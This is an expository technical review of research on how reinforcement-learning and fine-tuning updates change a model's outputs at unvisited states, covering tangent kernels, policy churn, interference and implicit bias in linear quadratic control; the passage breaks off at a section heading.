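In a language model, the last step before the softmax is a matrix $W$, the classifier, which turns a feature vector $\phi(s)$ into one logit per token. Tomihari uses this structure to split the kernel into two parts:

$$K(s_0, s_i) = \underbrace{\langle \phi(s_0), \phi(s_i) \rangle \, I}_{\text{feature similarity}} \; + \; \underbrace{W \, J_\phi(s_0) \, J_\phi(s_i)^\top \, W^\top}_{\text{feature gradients}}$$

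Here $J_\phi$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to all the parameters below the classifier.

The feature-similarity part comes from training the classifier. Each token has its own row in $W$, so an update to the logit of "56" at one state changes only the logit of "56" at other states, by an amount that depends on how much the two states' feature vectors overlap. The feature-gradient part comes from training the layers below. It can also change the logits of other tokens, so rewarding "56" might raise the logit of "fifty", and its effects can differ between contexts.

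Tomihari measured how much the features of distinct prompts overlap using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean was 0.606 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-3B, two fairly small language models. The lowest values were 0.247 and 0.042 respectively, so no pair in the sample pointed in opposing directions.

Tomihari proves that if feature products are never negative, the feature-similarity part of the kernel favours the sampled token in every context, meaning that no other token's log-probability rises by more before multiplication by the reward. The sampled token has the largest entry in the vector of pushes (the sampled action minus the current probabilities). Multiplying by a non-negative similarity preserves the order of the entries, and the softmax correction subtracts the same amount from each. So if a model earns a positive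 reward for "56" after an arithmetic question, this part of the kernel also pushes "56" up more than any other token in the middle of a poem. If the reward is negative, it pushes "56" down the most. Only the feature-gradient part can change which token is favoured to suit the poem.

This result may not extend to states inside a response, where almost all training states lie, because Tomihari computed the features at the end of 500 prompts, without any generated text. The paper also doesn't report the relative size of the two parts, and the first part would not matter much if it were small.

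### Rising confidence and falling diversity

Tomihari uses the result to explain why language models tend to become more confident and less varied under reinforcement learning. A model mostly samples tokens that already have a high probability. A positive reward raises that probability, and because the features at different states point in similar directions, the increase spreads to other states.

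The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If every response earned the same positive reward, the pushes on the logits would average to zero over the policy's own samples, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. The feature-similarity part would then also average to zero. For confidence to rise systematically, likely tokens also have to earn more reward than unlikely ones. Raising a token's probability at a state where it was improbable makes the distribution there flatter, at least initially. The explanation works best for tokens that are common in many contexts, such as the usual opening words of an answer.

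Tomihari first trained Pythia-2.8B on example answers, then ran six passes of reinforcement learning with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt, using scores from a separate reward model. The entropy of the first generated token, a measure of how spread out its distribution is, fell with every pass. Responses to the same prompt also became more alike in meaning and style. The average entropy was 1.52 after one pass on high-reward data alone, compared with 2.44 after one pass on low-reward data.

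Another test took the best of $N$ sampled responses from each model. The GRPO model's advantage shrank as $N$ grew, which suggests that some of the improvement came from concentrating probability on good responses the earlier model could already produce. A second algorithm, RLOO, gave similar results.

These findings fit the explanation but would also fit others, because none of these experiments varied how similar the features were. The most relevant evidence is a run in which Tomihari trained only the classifier for one pass. This kept the features fixed, so the feature-similarity part was the entire kernel. Reward barely improved. Tomihari then unfroze the remaining layers, and reward rose sharply in the next pass, faster than in ordinary GRPO training. This supports the claim that the feature-similarity part alone is too imprecise to teach a model much, but it does not show that this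 part causes the loss of diversity.

### Whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and usually changes its weights only slightly, so there is some reason to expect a stable kernel. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the infinite-width argument to pretrained networks, including the transformer decoders used in language models, provided they are wide enough. Whether a particular model is wide enough has to be tested.

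Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add an explicit penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. With a pull of strength $\lambda$, they prove that the weights after training time $t$ satisfy

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le 2L \, \|f_{\theta_0}(X) - Y\| \, \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights, and $f_{\theta_0}(X) - Y$ is the pretrained model's error on the training data. Without a pull, the last factor becomes $t$ and the bound grows without limit. With $\lambda = 1$ it never exceeds 1.

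From this, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and a linearised model, which is linear in its weights and therefore has a constant kernel. The proof assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent, and they state that it does not cover fine-tuning without the pull. Even with the pull, the bound grows roughly in proportion to training time. It also applies only to the outputs on the training inputs $X$, not at unvisited states.

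The measurements come from RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters and is small by current standards. It was trained with LoRA, which learns a small set of added weights, and with a more common loss and optimiser than those in the proofs. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and the linearised model was 0.106 with the strongest pull and 0.210 with none. On SST-2, where it judges whether a film review is positive, the divergence ranged from 0.320 to 0.578. The strongest pull gave the closest match on both tasks but also the lowest accuracy, 74.6% instead of 79.7% on CoLA and 89.3% instead of 91.6% on SST-2.

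Some of these gaps are large. On SST-2 without a pull, the value is 0.54. If the figures are per-example averages in natural logarithms, that is roughly the divergence between giving a label a probability of 0.97 and giving it 0.50. The paper's title suggests a closer match. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also point out that some of the fine-tuning runs in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* did not show kernel behaviour, and that a meaningful prompt was critical for it.

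Linear approximation seems to work better in reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for language models rewarded for automatically checkable answers, a linear approximation around the starting weights often matches the trained policy well, and the features hardly change. But the linearised policy uses the weight changes from the actual training run. The result therefore shows that the outputs respond almost linearly to those changes, but not that anyone could have predicted the changes from the starting kernel.

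Nguyen and colleagues also describe how a model can leave the kernel regime. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, they pretrained a network mostly on a few common classes and then rewarded it on the rare ones. Performance improved at first, then declined, while the loss on the common classes rose steadily. They see the same pattern in language models that train for a long time on hard problems, and think large departures from the original representations are the likely cause. Predictions based on the starting kernel would be least reliable in these runs.

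*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most weights and token log-probabilities moved along nearly straight lines during training, in 13 settings with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A straight-line fit typically explained more than 70% of the variation. This doesn't show that the kernel was constant, because a constant kernel comes from outputs being linear in the weights, not in time. In the five-state example, the kernel was constant, yet the logit at V rose more and more slowly. Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains the straight lines, but it assumes the kernel regime, so it isn't evidence for that regime.

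### Early movement and later confinement

Zhou and colleagues tracked the kernel directly, in small image classifiers that started from random weights. They collected the kernel values between pairs of inputs in a matrix $H$ and compared the matrices at two points in training by the kernel distance

$$S = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H H'^\top)}{\|H\|_F \, \|H'\|_F}$$

The distance between two kernel matrices is zero if they are equal up to an overall scale. The kernel changed substantially in roughly the first 2,000 training steps. Earlier work had concluded that it was approximately fixed after that. Zhou and colleagues found that it kept changing, but within a narrow range. Its distance from any reference point after step 2,000 first grew and then levelled off. They call this the cone effect.

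Zhou and colleagues tested whether the kernel's later movement mattered by switching networks from normal to linearised training at different points and continuing to step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, even among switches made after step 2,000. The kernel's confined movement was therefore still changing how the networks classified images they had not trained on, and freezing the kernel at step 2,000 would have left out that effect. They also give a counterexample where the kernel never settled, and they do not know what separates the two cases.

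A pretrained language model may already be past the early phase of training, when the kernel changes rapidly. But the experiments used supervised training on a fixed set of images. In reinforcement learning, the data change as the policy changes, which could cause the kernel to start changing rapidly again.

For many purposes it would be enough for the relative influence of one training example on other inputs to stay roughly stable, even if the kernel changes. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a paper on models that process images as well as text, acknowledges that the kernel can change during training, but relies on a finding by Ren and Sutherland that this relative influence stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Relative influence was also what mattered in the one-unit network above, where the prediction for U would still have been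 correct if the kernel had only quadrupled everywhere.

### Value functions with changing batches and targets

Much of deep reinforcement learning trains a value function $Q$ by temporal-difference learning. The target for an action is the reward plus the network's own estimate of the discounted value of the best next action, so both the batches and the targets change during training. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) extends the kernel theory to this case.

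They hold the batch and the targets fixed for an interval, with a frozen copy of the network supplying the targets, and then move on to the next batch. If the batch $X$ has targets $y$ and the interval starts at time $t_b$, the value of any input $x$ at time $t$ is

$$Q_t(x) = Q_{t_b}(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(e^{-(t-t_b)K(X,X)} - I\big)\big(Q_{t_b}(X) - y\big)$$

The last bracket is the error on the batch. The exponential determines how much of this error training has removed so far, and the kernel terms in front spread the correction to $x$, whether or not $x$ is in the batch.

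Even when the kernel never changes, the order of the batches affects the value at an unvisited state. Suppose all values start at 0, the target is 1 at state A and 0 at state B, and the kernel is 1 between each state and itself and 0.6 between A and B. State C is unvisited, and its kernel with both A and B is 0.5. Training on A until it fits raises B to 0.6 and C to 0.5. Training on B until it fits then lowers B to 0 and C to 0.2. In the opposite order, B already matches its target, so training on it changes nothing, and C ends at 0.5 after training on A.

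The theorem describes value functions, not action probabilities, and a small change in value can cause a large change in probability. If an agent always takes the action with the highest value, a shift of 0.02 in one value can reverse its choice between actions valued at 0.51 and 0.50, while a shift of 0.3 does not change its choice between actions valued at 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem also assumes infinite width and a deterministic environment.

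St-Arnaud and colleagues tested the formula in a grid world where the agent has to find a key and open a door, using the formula instead of a network to estimate values. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to near zero. This shows that the formula can follow changing data, but not how closely a finite network would match the formula's values at unvisited states.

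### When to trust a prediction at an unvisited state

A prediction from the kernel is trustworthy if the steps are small, the updates are few and the kernel changes little. People can measure all three, as long as they can feed the network the unvisited state they care about.

Comparing the actual change in the logits at $s_0$, measured on an updated copy of the network, with the first-order value $J(s_0)\,\Delta\theta$ tests whether the step is small enough for the formula. Standard software computes this product without storing the whole matrix $J$. Halving the step should cut the error, the difference between the two values, to about a quarter. If the error falls much less, either the step is too large or rounding errors dominate, which can happen with low-precision weights.

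The number of updates matters partly because small errors add up. In reinforcement learning, it also matters because the policy generates its own data, so later batches contain states, actions and returns that were not in the first. This would happen even if the kernel were perfectly constant. The KL divergence between the current and starting policies, measured at the states the agent visits, roughly indicates how much the data has changed. The number of updates is a less informative measure, since a hundred tiny updates can change the policy less than one large one.

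One can check the whole run by comparing the trained policy with its linearised version at $s_0$, as Nguyen and colleagues do on their own data. But this requires the final weights, so it can only test an explanation after training, not forecast the result. Wang and colleagues' method might provide a forecast without a kernel. It extrapolates the straight-line movement of the weights from early checkpoints to later ones. With regular returns to real training, it matched the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning 6.1 times faster. One could query the extrapolated model at any prompt, but matching benchmark scores is a much looser test than matching the probability of a rare action.

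One can measure kernel drift by computing the kernel at several checkpoints on a sample that includes both visited states and the unvisited states of interest. This can be quick in small models. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used 32 inputs and a small subset of the weights, and the calculation took 33 to 245 seconds, compared with 187 to 46,096 seconds for the fine-tuning. For a model with a large vocabulary, one would have to restrict the calculation to the logits of a few relevant tokens.

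The kernel distance condenses all this into one number, which can be small even when the prediction is poor. In the one-unit network, the distance between the starting and final kernels over V and U is only 0.035, yet the prediction missed more than a quarter of the actual rise at U. It is safer to check whether the individual entries that connect the unvisited state to the visited ones have changed relative to the visited states' own entries.

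## Measured policy change outside the training batch

The simplest way to measure how much an update changes the policy outside its batch is to compare the policy just before and just after the update. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* for agents that learn to play Atari video games. A single update typically changed the agent's preferred action in 6% to 9% of states, a rapid change they call policy churn.

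### How often the preferred action changes

Schaul and colleagues define the policy change at a state as the probability mass that moves from some actions to others:

$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\big|$$

If the probabilities of two actions go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, $W$ is 0.1. The value-based agents in the study learn $Q(s,a)$ and follow a greedy policy, which puts all its probability on the action with the highest estimated value. At each state, $W$ is therefore 1 if the preferred action has changed and 0 if it hasn't. The average of $W$ over many states is the share of states where the preferred action has changed.

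The study covers two agents on 15 games, with three runs per game. DoubleDQN has 1.7 million parameters and trains on batches of 32 states. R2D2 has 5.5 million parameters and a memory for earlier frames, and it trains with a different optimiser on batches of 2,560 states. Both agents keep an older copy of the network to compute learning targets. Schaul and colleagues compared this copy with the current network when the copy was exactly one update behind. The preferred action differed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. On six 3D environments, R2D2's preferred action changed in about 20% of states per update.

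DoubleDQN makes about ten million updates, so its preferred action in an average state changes around a million times during training. Many of these changes are switches back and forth between actions. After 100 updates, R2D2's policy usually differed from the original in 20% to 60% of states, which was not much more than after 20 updates.

Few of these changes can be improvements. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after the agent's score had levelled off at arguably the best possible value. The agent can keep its score because the choice of action hardly matters in many states, for example while the ball is moving away from the paddle. In Catch, a toy game with a falling ball and a paddle, the late changes were concentrated in states where several actions were equally good.

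The measured number of updates needed to change the greedy policy in 10% of states is about 1, far lower than most surveyed practitioners expected. Schaul and colleagues asked over 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original DQN agent, to estimate this number. Their answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, with a median of 1,000.

The states in these measurements came from the replay buffer, the agent's memory of past steps. The agent had therefore visited all of them, though nearly all were outside the current batch. It would usually train on them again, since each step enters about eight of DoubleDQN's batches on average. Updating a table would have changed only the 32 states in the batch, about 0.003% of a million-step buffer, so almost all of the 9% must have come through shared parameters. This result is strong evidence of spillover, but only indirect evidence about unvisited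 states.

The greedy policies also inflate the figure, because a tiny change in value can switch the preferred action. If two actions valued at 0.51 and 0.50 swap values, $W$ is 1, whereas a softmax policy with the same numbers as logits would have a $W$ of 0.005. The 9% therefore can't be used to estimate the change in a stochastic policy. Schaul and colleagues did find comparable policy change in preliminary runs of IMPALA, an agent that trains a stochastic policy alongside a value function, but the change fell to zero as they lowered the learning rate to zero.

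### Which causes the ablations exclude

Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes by ablation, changing one part of the set-up at a time.

| Suspected cause | Test | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant actions | Give the agent all 18 Atari actions in every game, or three copies of each | Similar churn with all 18 actions, and no concentration of switches among equivalent actions |
| Small gaps between action values | Use Advantage Learning, which lowers the values of all but the best action | Substantial fall |
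| Changing data | Fix the policy that collects the data after 50 million frames | Still high |
| Changing targets | Also train on actual returns instead of the network's own estimates | Similar to normal training |
| A deep network | Freeze every layer except the last | Sharp fall |

These tests rule out redundant actions, changing data and changing targets as the main cause of churn, but they don't rule out small gaps between action values. Churn fell when the gaps widened, as one would expect if spillover causes many switches by reversing the ranking of actions with nearly equal values.

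Churn rose with the number of trainable layers, with the largest increase from one layer to two. When only the last layer is trainable, the values are linear in the trainable weights, and the tangent kernel is a fixed inner product of features. All states still share those weights, so sharing alone is not enough to produce churn at the usual rate. But freezing the other layers also removes most of the trainable parameters and stops the features from changing, and the test cannot show which of these matters more.

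Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn needs both a nonlinear network, in which each update can affect all states, and noisy updates, for example from small batches or high learning rates. The evidence for the first condition is better, because function approximation was by far the factor most closely associated with churn in Catch. The evidence for noise is more circumstantial. Churn after convergence fell when they cut the learning rate in Catch to a tenth, and a digit classifier changed its label for each image only about ten times on average during training.

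### Churn as a source of exploration

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never discover a better one. DoubleDQN therefore normally takes a random action 1% of the time. Schaul and colleagues stopped the random actions after the first 2% of training, and in many games the agent still learned well. Its greedy policy changed so often that it tried a wide range of behaviour anyway.

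In another experiment, the agent acted with the older copy of its network, which changes only once every 7,500 updates. This removed most of the churn from its behaviour and sometimes lowered its score, even when it still took random actions. With neither churn nor random actions, performance collapsed in most games.

Exploration requires much less churn than these agents produce. Agents kept most of the benefit when they chose actions with a copy of the policy refreshed about every 1,000 updates, and Advantage Learning trained successfully without random actions despite its lower churn. Removing random actions hurt R2D2 more than DoubleDQN, and R2D2 did worse without them in about half of the games.

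Churn helps exploration only if the agent can learn from what it tries. When spillover makes the agent prefer a bad action, the agent takes it, gets a poor return and can correct the estimate. It can't make this correction at a state it never visits. The fixed-data ablation also removed the correction, because a frozen policy collected the data while a copy of it continued to learn. Although the frozen policy was good, the copy's performance could become unstable or collapse. Schaul and colleagues think churn partly explains this.

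### How value churn and policy churn feed each other

Many agents train a critic, which estimates values, alongside an actor, which is the policy. Tang and Berseth show in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* how churn in one can cause errors in the other. The actor learns to favour actions to which the critic assigns high values, and the actor's choices determine which values enter the critic's targets.

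Suppose that at state B, "right" is worth 0.5 and "left" 0.4, and that an update for some other state raises the critic's estimate for "left" at B to 0.6. The next time the actor trains on B, it shifts towards "left". State C leads to B with no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The critic's target for C should be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but once the actor chooses "left" at B, the target is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Training on C then moves the critic's estimate for C towards the wrong value, and that update also changes its estimates at other states. Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect.

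An unvisited state can be part of such a chain. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a value function with a fixed kernel that trains on only some of the states:

$$\partial_t V_t(X) = K(X, X_{\text{train}})\,\big(T^\pi V_t - V_t\big)(X_{\text{train}})$$

The last bracket is the gap between the targets and the current values at the training states. The targets $T^\pi V_t$ can contain values of states outside the training set, for example when the data include a step into such a state but no step out of it. Training changes the values of these outside states through the kernel, which then changes the targets at the training states. A stronger kernel between training states and outside states makes the network generalise more, but also leaves more room for instability.

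*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) trained PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, in a small four-room grid world. PPO changed its policy based on early, inaccurate value estimates, and the new policy avoided the regions where the agent could have gathered data to correct those estimates. Value churn and severe forgetting followed at around iteration 80. The churn affected which states the agent visited, so the usual assumption that a later batch will repair the damage did not hold. An alternative method, which held the policy under evaluation fixed while a second policy kept collecting data, reached the optimal policy.

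Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the normal training objective. At each step, the algorithm draws a second batch $B_{\text{ref}}$ from the buffer and measures how far the network's outputs there have moved since the previous step. For the critic, the penalty is

$$L = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{ref}}|} \sum_{(s,a) \in B_{\text{ref}}} \big(Q_{\theta_t}(s,a) - Q_{\theta_{t-1}}(s,a)\big)^2$$

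For a stochastic actor, CHAIN replaces the squared difference with the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Ideally the penalty would apply to the change from the coming update, but the new parameters do not exist yet, so CHAIN acts one step late and partly reverses the last change. It penalises helpful changes as much as harmful ones, and it does not directly constrain the policy at unvisited states because its reference states come from the buffer.

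CHAIN reduced churn in all the online agents that Tang and Berseth tested, and it usually improved performance. DoubleDQN learned faster and reached higher scores in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. PPO earned more reward in most of the simulated robot tasks. With two other actor-critic methods, TD3 and SAC, penalizing churn in the actor often helped, while penalizing it in the critic helped only slightly. Results on fixed datasets were less consistent. Penalizing churn in the actor raised AWAC's score from 81 to 100 on a task with a robotic hand, but lowered IQL's from 30 to 27 in a large maze.

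The gains were largest in bigger networks, which also churned more. In networks with layers four times as wide as usual, CHAIN raised PPO's average return after ten million steps from 3,014 to 4,917 on the four-legged Ant robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on the Humanoid. CHAIN helped at almost every network size under both learning-rate settings that Tang and Berseth tried, which makes it less likely that it worked simply by slowing all learning down, as a lower learning rate would.

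### Measuring whether a change helps or harms

Churn measures the size of a change but not whether the change is good. Measures based on gradient alignment try to capture both. If $L(s)$ is the loss at state $s$, a small update for state $s_i$ changes the loss at another state $s_0$ by about

$$\Delta L(s_0) \approx -\alpha \, \nabla_\theta L(s_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(s_i)$$

The update for $s_i$ also lowers the loss at $s_0$ if the loss gradients at the two states point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (Liu, White and colleagues, 2020) points out that the tangent kernel alone cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose the kernel between states A and B is 0.6, the learning rate is 0.1, and the value at A is 0.3 too low. An update at A raises the value at B by 0.018. If the value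 at B was 0.2 too low, its error shrinks to 0.182, but if it was 0.2 too high, the error grows to 0.218.

An experiment with two rooms shows how much harm updates at other states can do. The agent has to move up and to the right in the first room, and down and to the left in the second. The state includes the room number, so a network could in principle keep the two rooms separate. The agent trained for 10,000 steps in the first room and 70,000 in the second, then returned to the first. An agent whose features kept the rooms separate had lost nothing. A DQN agent with the Adam optimiser relearned the first room more slowly than it would have learned it from scratch, and one with RMSProp never recovered the best policy. Even at states the agent has already visited, updates made while those states are missing from the batches for a long time can do damage that later data do not fully repair.

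Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure that needs less computation and no gradients. They average the squared difference between target and estimate over a sample from the buffer, before and after an update, and count any increase as interference. They trained 36 variants of a DQN-like agent with a target network, ten times each, on two small control tasks. Agents with more interference tended to fall further below their own best earlier performance. The correlation was strong, but the researchers acknowledge that factors such as exploration could also contribute to these drops.

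Networks with larger hidden layers had more interference. This is compatible with the theory that width keeps the kernel constant, because a constant kernel can still have large entries between states that need different actions. The ablations of Schaul and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the 2020 paper's finding that updates to the last layer cause significantly more interference than updates to the layers below. One possible reason is that the 2020 paper measures lost return, while churn also includes switches that don't reduce return.

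### Value networks that update almost like tables

Some researchers use "interference" for any effect, harmful or helpful, that an update at one state has on another state. Too little interference in this sense is also a problem, because a network without any would not generalise. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that temporal-difference learning tends to produce networks with too little interference.

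Bengio and colleagues measured how an update for one moment of an Atari game changed the loss at moments shortly before and after it. When the network learned from fixed, accurate targets, the loss usually fell at the ten or so steps on either side too. With ordinary Q-learning, this reduction was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. Gradients at neighbouring moments became more alike as the targets depended more on actual returns and less on the network's own estimates. In policy gradient agents trained on an image-classification game, they found mostly weak correlations between interference and generalisation to new images.

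Lyle and colleagues offer an explanation based on splitting the error in a value function into patterns, some smooth, with similar errors at successive states, and others jagged. When values are stored in a table, temporal-difference learning shrinks each pattern by a factor of $e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$ after training time $t$, where $\lambda$ is 1 for a constant pattern and −1 for one that alternates at every step. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the alternating pattern shrinks about 200 times as fast as the constant one. Training on actual returns would shrink all patterns at the same rate. With temporal-difference learning, a value network therefore has jagged targets early in training, and to fit them it has to learn to respond differently to neighbouring states.

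Lyle and colleagues updated a network on one transition at a time, always from the same starting parameters, and recorded the resulting changes at all sampled states in a matrix. They call the rank of this matrix, after discarding negligible components, the update rank. In a table, each update changes only its own entry, so the matrix has full rank. If a single parameter determined all values, every update would produce the same pattern of changes, and the rank would be one.

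In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of DQN agents rose well above its initial level within about five million frames, and their updates came to resemble tabular updates. Without rewards, the rank stayed low. Lyle and colleagues then compared actors and critics on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Early in training, a critic with its own network had a higher update rank than the actors in every game, though the actors overtook it later in some games. The early result supports the claim that policy gradient training leads to more generalisation between states. When the actor and critic shared a network, the actor's gradients lowered the critic's update rank, though how much varied greatly between games.

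The finding that a value network updates almost like a table is probably compatible with the finding that its preferred action changes in 9% of states at every step. Update rank describes the pattern of the changes in value but is a poor guide to their size, and where two actions have nearly equal values, even a very small change can reverse the choice. A value network may therefore generalise too little to be useful in a new state and still constantly change its preferred actions in familiar ones.

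Update rank and churn are both measured only at states from the agent's own experience. To test generalisation to new levels, Lyle and colleagues trained fresh networks to match the action probabilities of finished PPO policies at the states the PPO agents had visited. In several games, including bigfish and climber, the imitators clearly outperformed the originals on levels neither had seen, so the two behaved differently at unvisited states. Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement to the imitators' fixed targets and the absence of temporal-difference updates.

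## What a fully trained policy does at states it never visited

The first-order formula predicts what one small update does at an unvisited state. A full training run makes many such updates, and each can change which states the agent visits next. The final policy may do well at every visited state and still do badly elsewhere, because many policies agree at the visited states and differ at the others. The training algorithm determines which of these policies results.

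### Many policies fit the same data

A problem is underdetermined if the data allow more than one solution. In the example with five states, the agent visited only V, whose description is (1, 0, 0). The second and third weights have no effect at V, so any values for them fit the data equally well. At U2, whose description is (0, 1, 0), the probability of action 1 depends only on the second weight and could be anything between 0 and 1. It stayed at 0.50 because the second weight started at 0 and gradient descent never changed it.

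An algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach particular solutions. In supervised learning this bias is often helpful, because gradient descent tends to find solutions that work on new data, even though plenty of others would fit the training data but fail on new data. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) examines whether policy gradient has a similarly helpful bias.

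### A linear controller and its training cost

They study a standard problem from control engineering, the linear quadratic regulator. The state $x$ is a list of $D$ numbers that changes at each step according to

$$x_h = A x_{h-1} + B u_{h-1}$$

The matrix $A$ describes what the system does on its own, and $B$ describes the effect of the control $u$. The controller is a matrix $K$ that sets $u_h = K x_h$. This policy is deterministic, so the results apply to action probabilities only by analogy. Razin and colleagues compute the gradient exactly by differentiating through the system's known equations instead of sampling actions.

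The controller should bring the state to zero. For a set $S$ of training starts and a horizon of $H$ steps, the training cost is

$$J(K; S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x_0 \in S} \sum_{h=0}^{H} \big\|(A + BK)^h x_0\big\|^2$$

The cost does not penalize controls, and $B$ lets the controller push the state in any direction. A controller therefore minimizes the training cost exactly when it brings every training start $x_0$ to zero in one step, so that $(A + BK)x_0 = 0$. If the training starts do not span the whole space, infinitely many controllers do this. They all apply the same controls at the training starts but can differ arbitrarily in directions orthogonal to all of them.

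The assumption that controls are not penalised is important. With a penalty, the best controller may take many steps to bring the state close to zero, and the trajectory can pass through every direction of the state space. Razin and colleagues give one example with penalised controls in which only one controller minimises the training cost, and another in which the problem stays underdetermined.

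They use two measures of how badly a controller does at new starts. Both take a set $U$ of unit-length starts that are orthogonal to each other and to all the training starts, and that together cover all the missing directions:

$$E_{\text{opt}}(K) = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{x_0 \in U} \big\|(A + BK)x_0\big\|^2 \qquad\qquad E_{\text{cost}}(K) = J(K; U) - J^*(U)$$

The optimality measure $E_{\text{opt}}$ is the average squared length of the state after one step. The cost measure $E_{\text{cost}}$ is how much the cost of the whole trajectory exceeds the lowest possible cost, $J^*(U)$. Razin and colleagues divide each measure by its value for a baseline controller, which is optimal at the training starts and applies no control at the starts in $U$. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

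### Directions that training never reaches

Training starts from $K = 0$. Proposition 1 shows that, after any number of updates, the controller still applies zero control at every state orthogonal to all the states visited in training. Each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of visited states, so each row of $K$ is too, and its inner product with a state orthogonal to them all is zero. This extends the zero-kernel case from a single update to the whole run.

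In a system whose state is two numbers and whose matrices $A$ and $B$ are both the identity, the state stays where it is unless the controller moves it. If training starts only from (1, 0), the controller never learns to push along the second axis, so every trajectory from there stays on the first. The controller learns to bring (1, 0) to zero, but from (0, 1) the state never moves, and it adds 1 to the cost at each of the $H$ steps. Razin and colleagues prove that when $A$ and $B$ are both the identity, both ratios stay at 1 for any number of dimensions and any set of training starts.

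The control at (0, 1) is zero only because training started from a zero matrix. If $K$ had started with other values, the controller would have kept its original response there. The result also depends on plain gradient descent. Adam can change the controls in orthogonal directions, just as the sign-based step in the earlier example changed U3 after training at U1. A policy that sampled its controls at random would soon leave the first axis, so the stochastic policies common in reinforcement learning would not get stuck in this way.

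### Learning from states along the way

Now suppose that the system swaps the two numbers at every step unless the controller intervenes. With a horizon of 2, the first trajectory goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back to (1, 0), so it passes through the direction that the training start left out. With the learning rate that Razin and colleagues choose, which is 1/4 here, a single update gives

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

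This controller brings (1, 0) to zero in one step. It takes (0, 1) to (0.5, 0), whereas under the baseline that state goes to (1, 0). Both error ratios are therefore 0.25.

Training stops there, with only half of the necessary correction made at (0, 1), because the training cost is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The state now goes from (1, 0) straight to zero and never reaches (0, 1) again, so no later trajectory contains the information needed to complete the correction.

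Proposition 2 extends the example to a system that moves a single 1 around a circle of $D$ positions. If the horizon is a multiple of $D$, both ratios after training are at most

$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

For $D = 5$, this value is 0.64 at a horizon of 5 and 0.026 at a horizon of 45. A longer horizon helps because the first trajectory goes round the circle more times, which gives the other directions nearly as much weight in the update as the training start.

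The improvement is less impressive than the paper's title suggests, because its "unseen initial states" include states the agent visited during training. The state (0, 1) was not a training start, but the agent passed through it. The same is true of each of the $D$ positions on the circle. Mixtures such as (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) may be unvisited, but a linear controller's response to a mixture is the same mixture of its responses to the visited states. Proposition 2 therefore shows that policy gradient can learn from everything along a trajectory, and Proposition 1 shows that a linear controller learns nothing about directions outside it.

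### Why the smallest controller does not win

In linear regression, gradient descent starting from zero weights converges to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Each update is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights never gain a component outside the span of those inputs. One might expect the same of a linear controller trained the same way.

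But among all controllers with the lowest training cost, the one with the smallest norm is the baseline, which applies no control in the missing directions. In the swap example its squared norm is 1, and the trained controller's is 1.25. For the circle of $D$ positions, the squared norms differ by

$$\sum_{d=2}^{D} \left(1 - \frac{2(d-1)}{H+D}\right)^2$$

The difference is positive whenever the system has more than one dimension, so policy gradient does not minimise the norm. The argument from regression fails because the gradient depends on every state on the trajectory, and these states can lie outside the span of the initial states used in training.

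The smallest-norm rule also fails if all the visited states count as training inputs. A controller that brings both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to zero has a squared norm of 2, so the trained controller lies between the two solutions the rule could give. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity.

### Random systems

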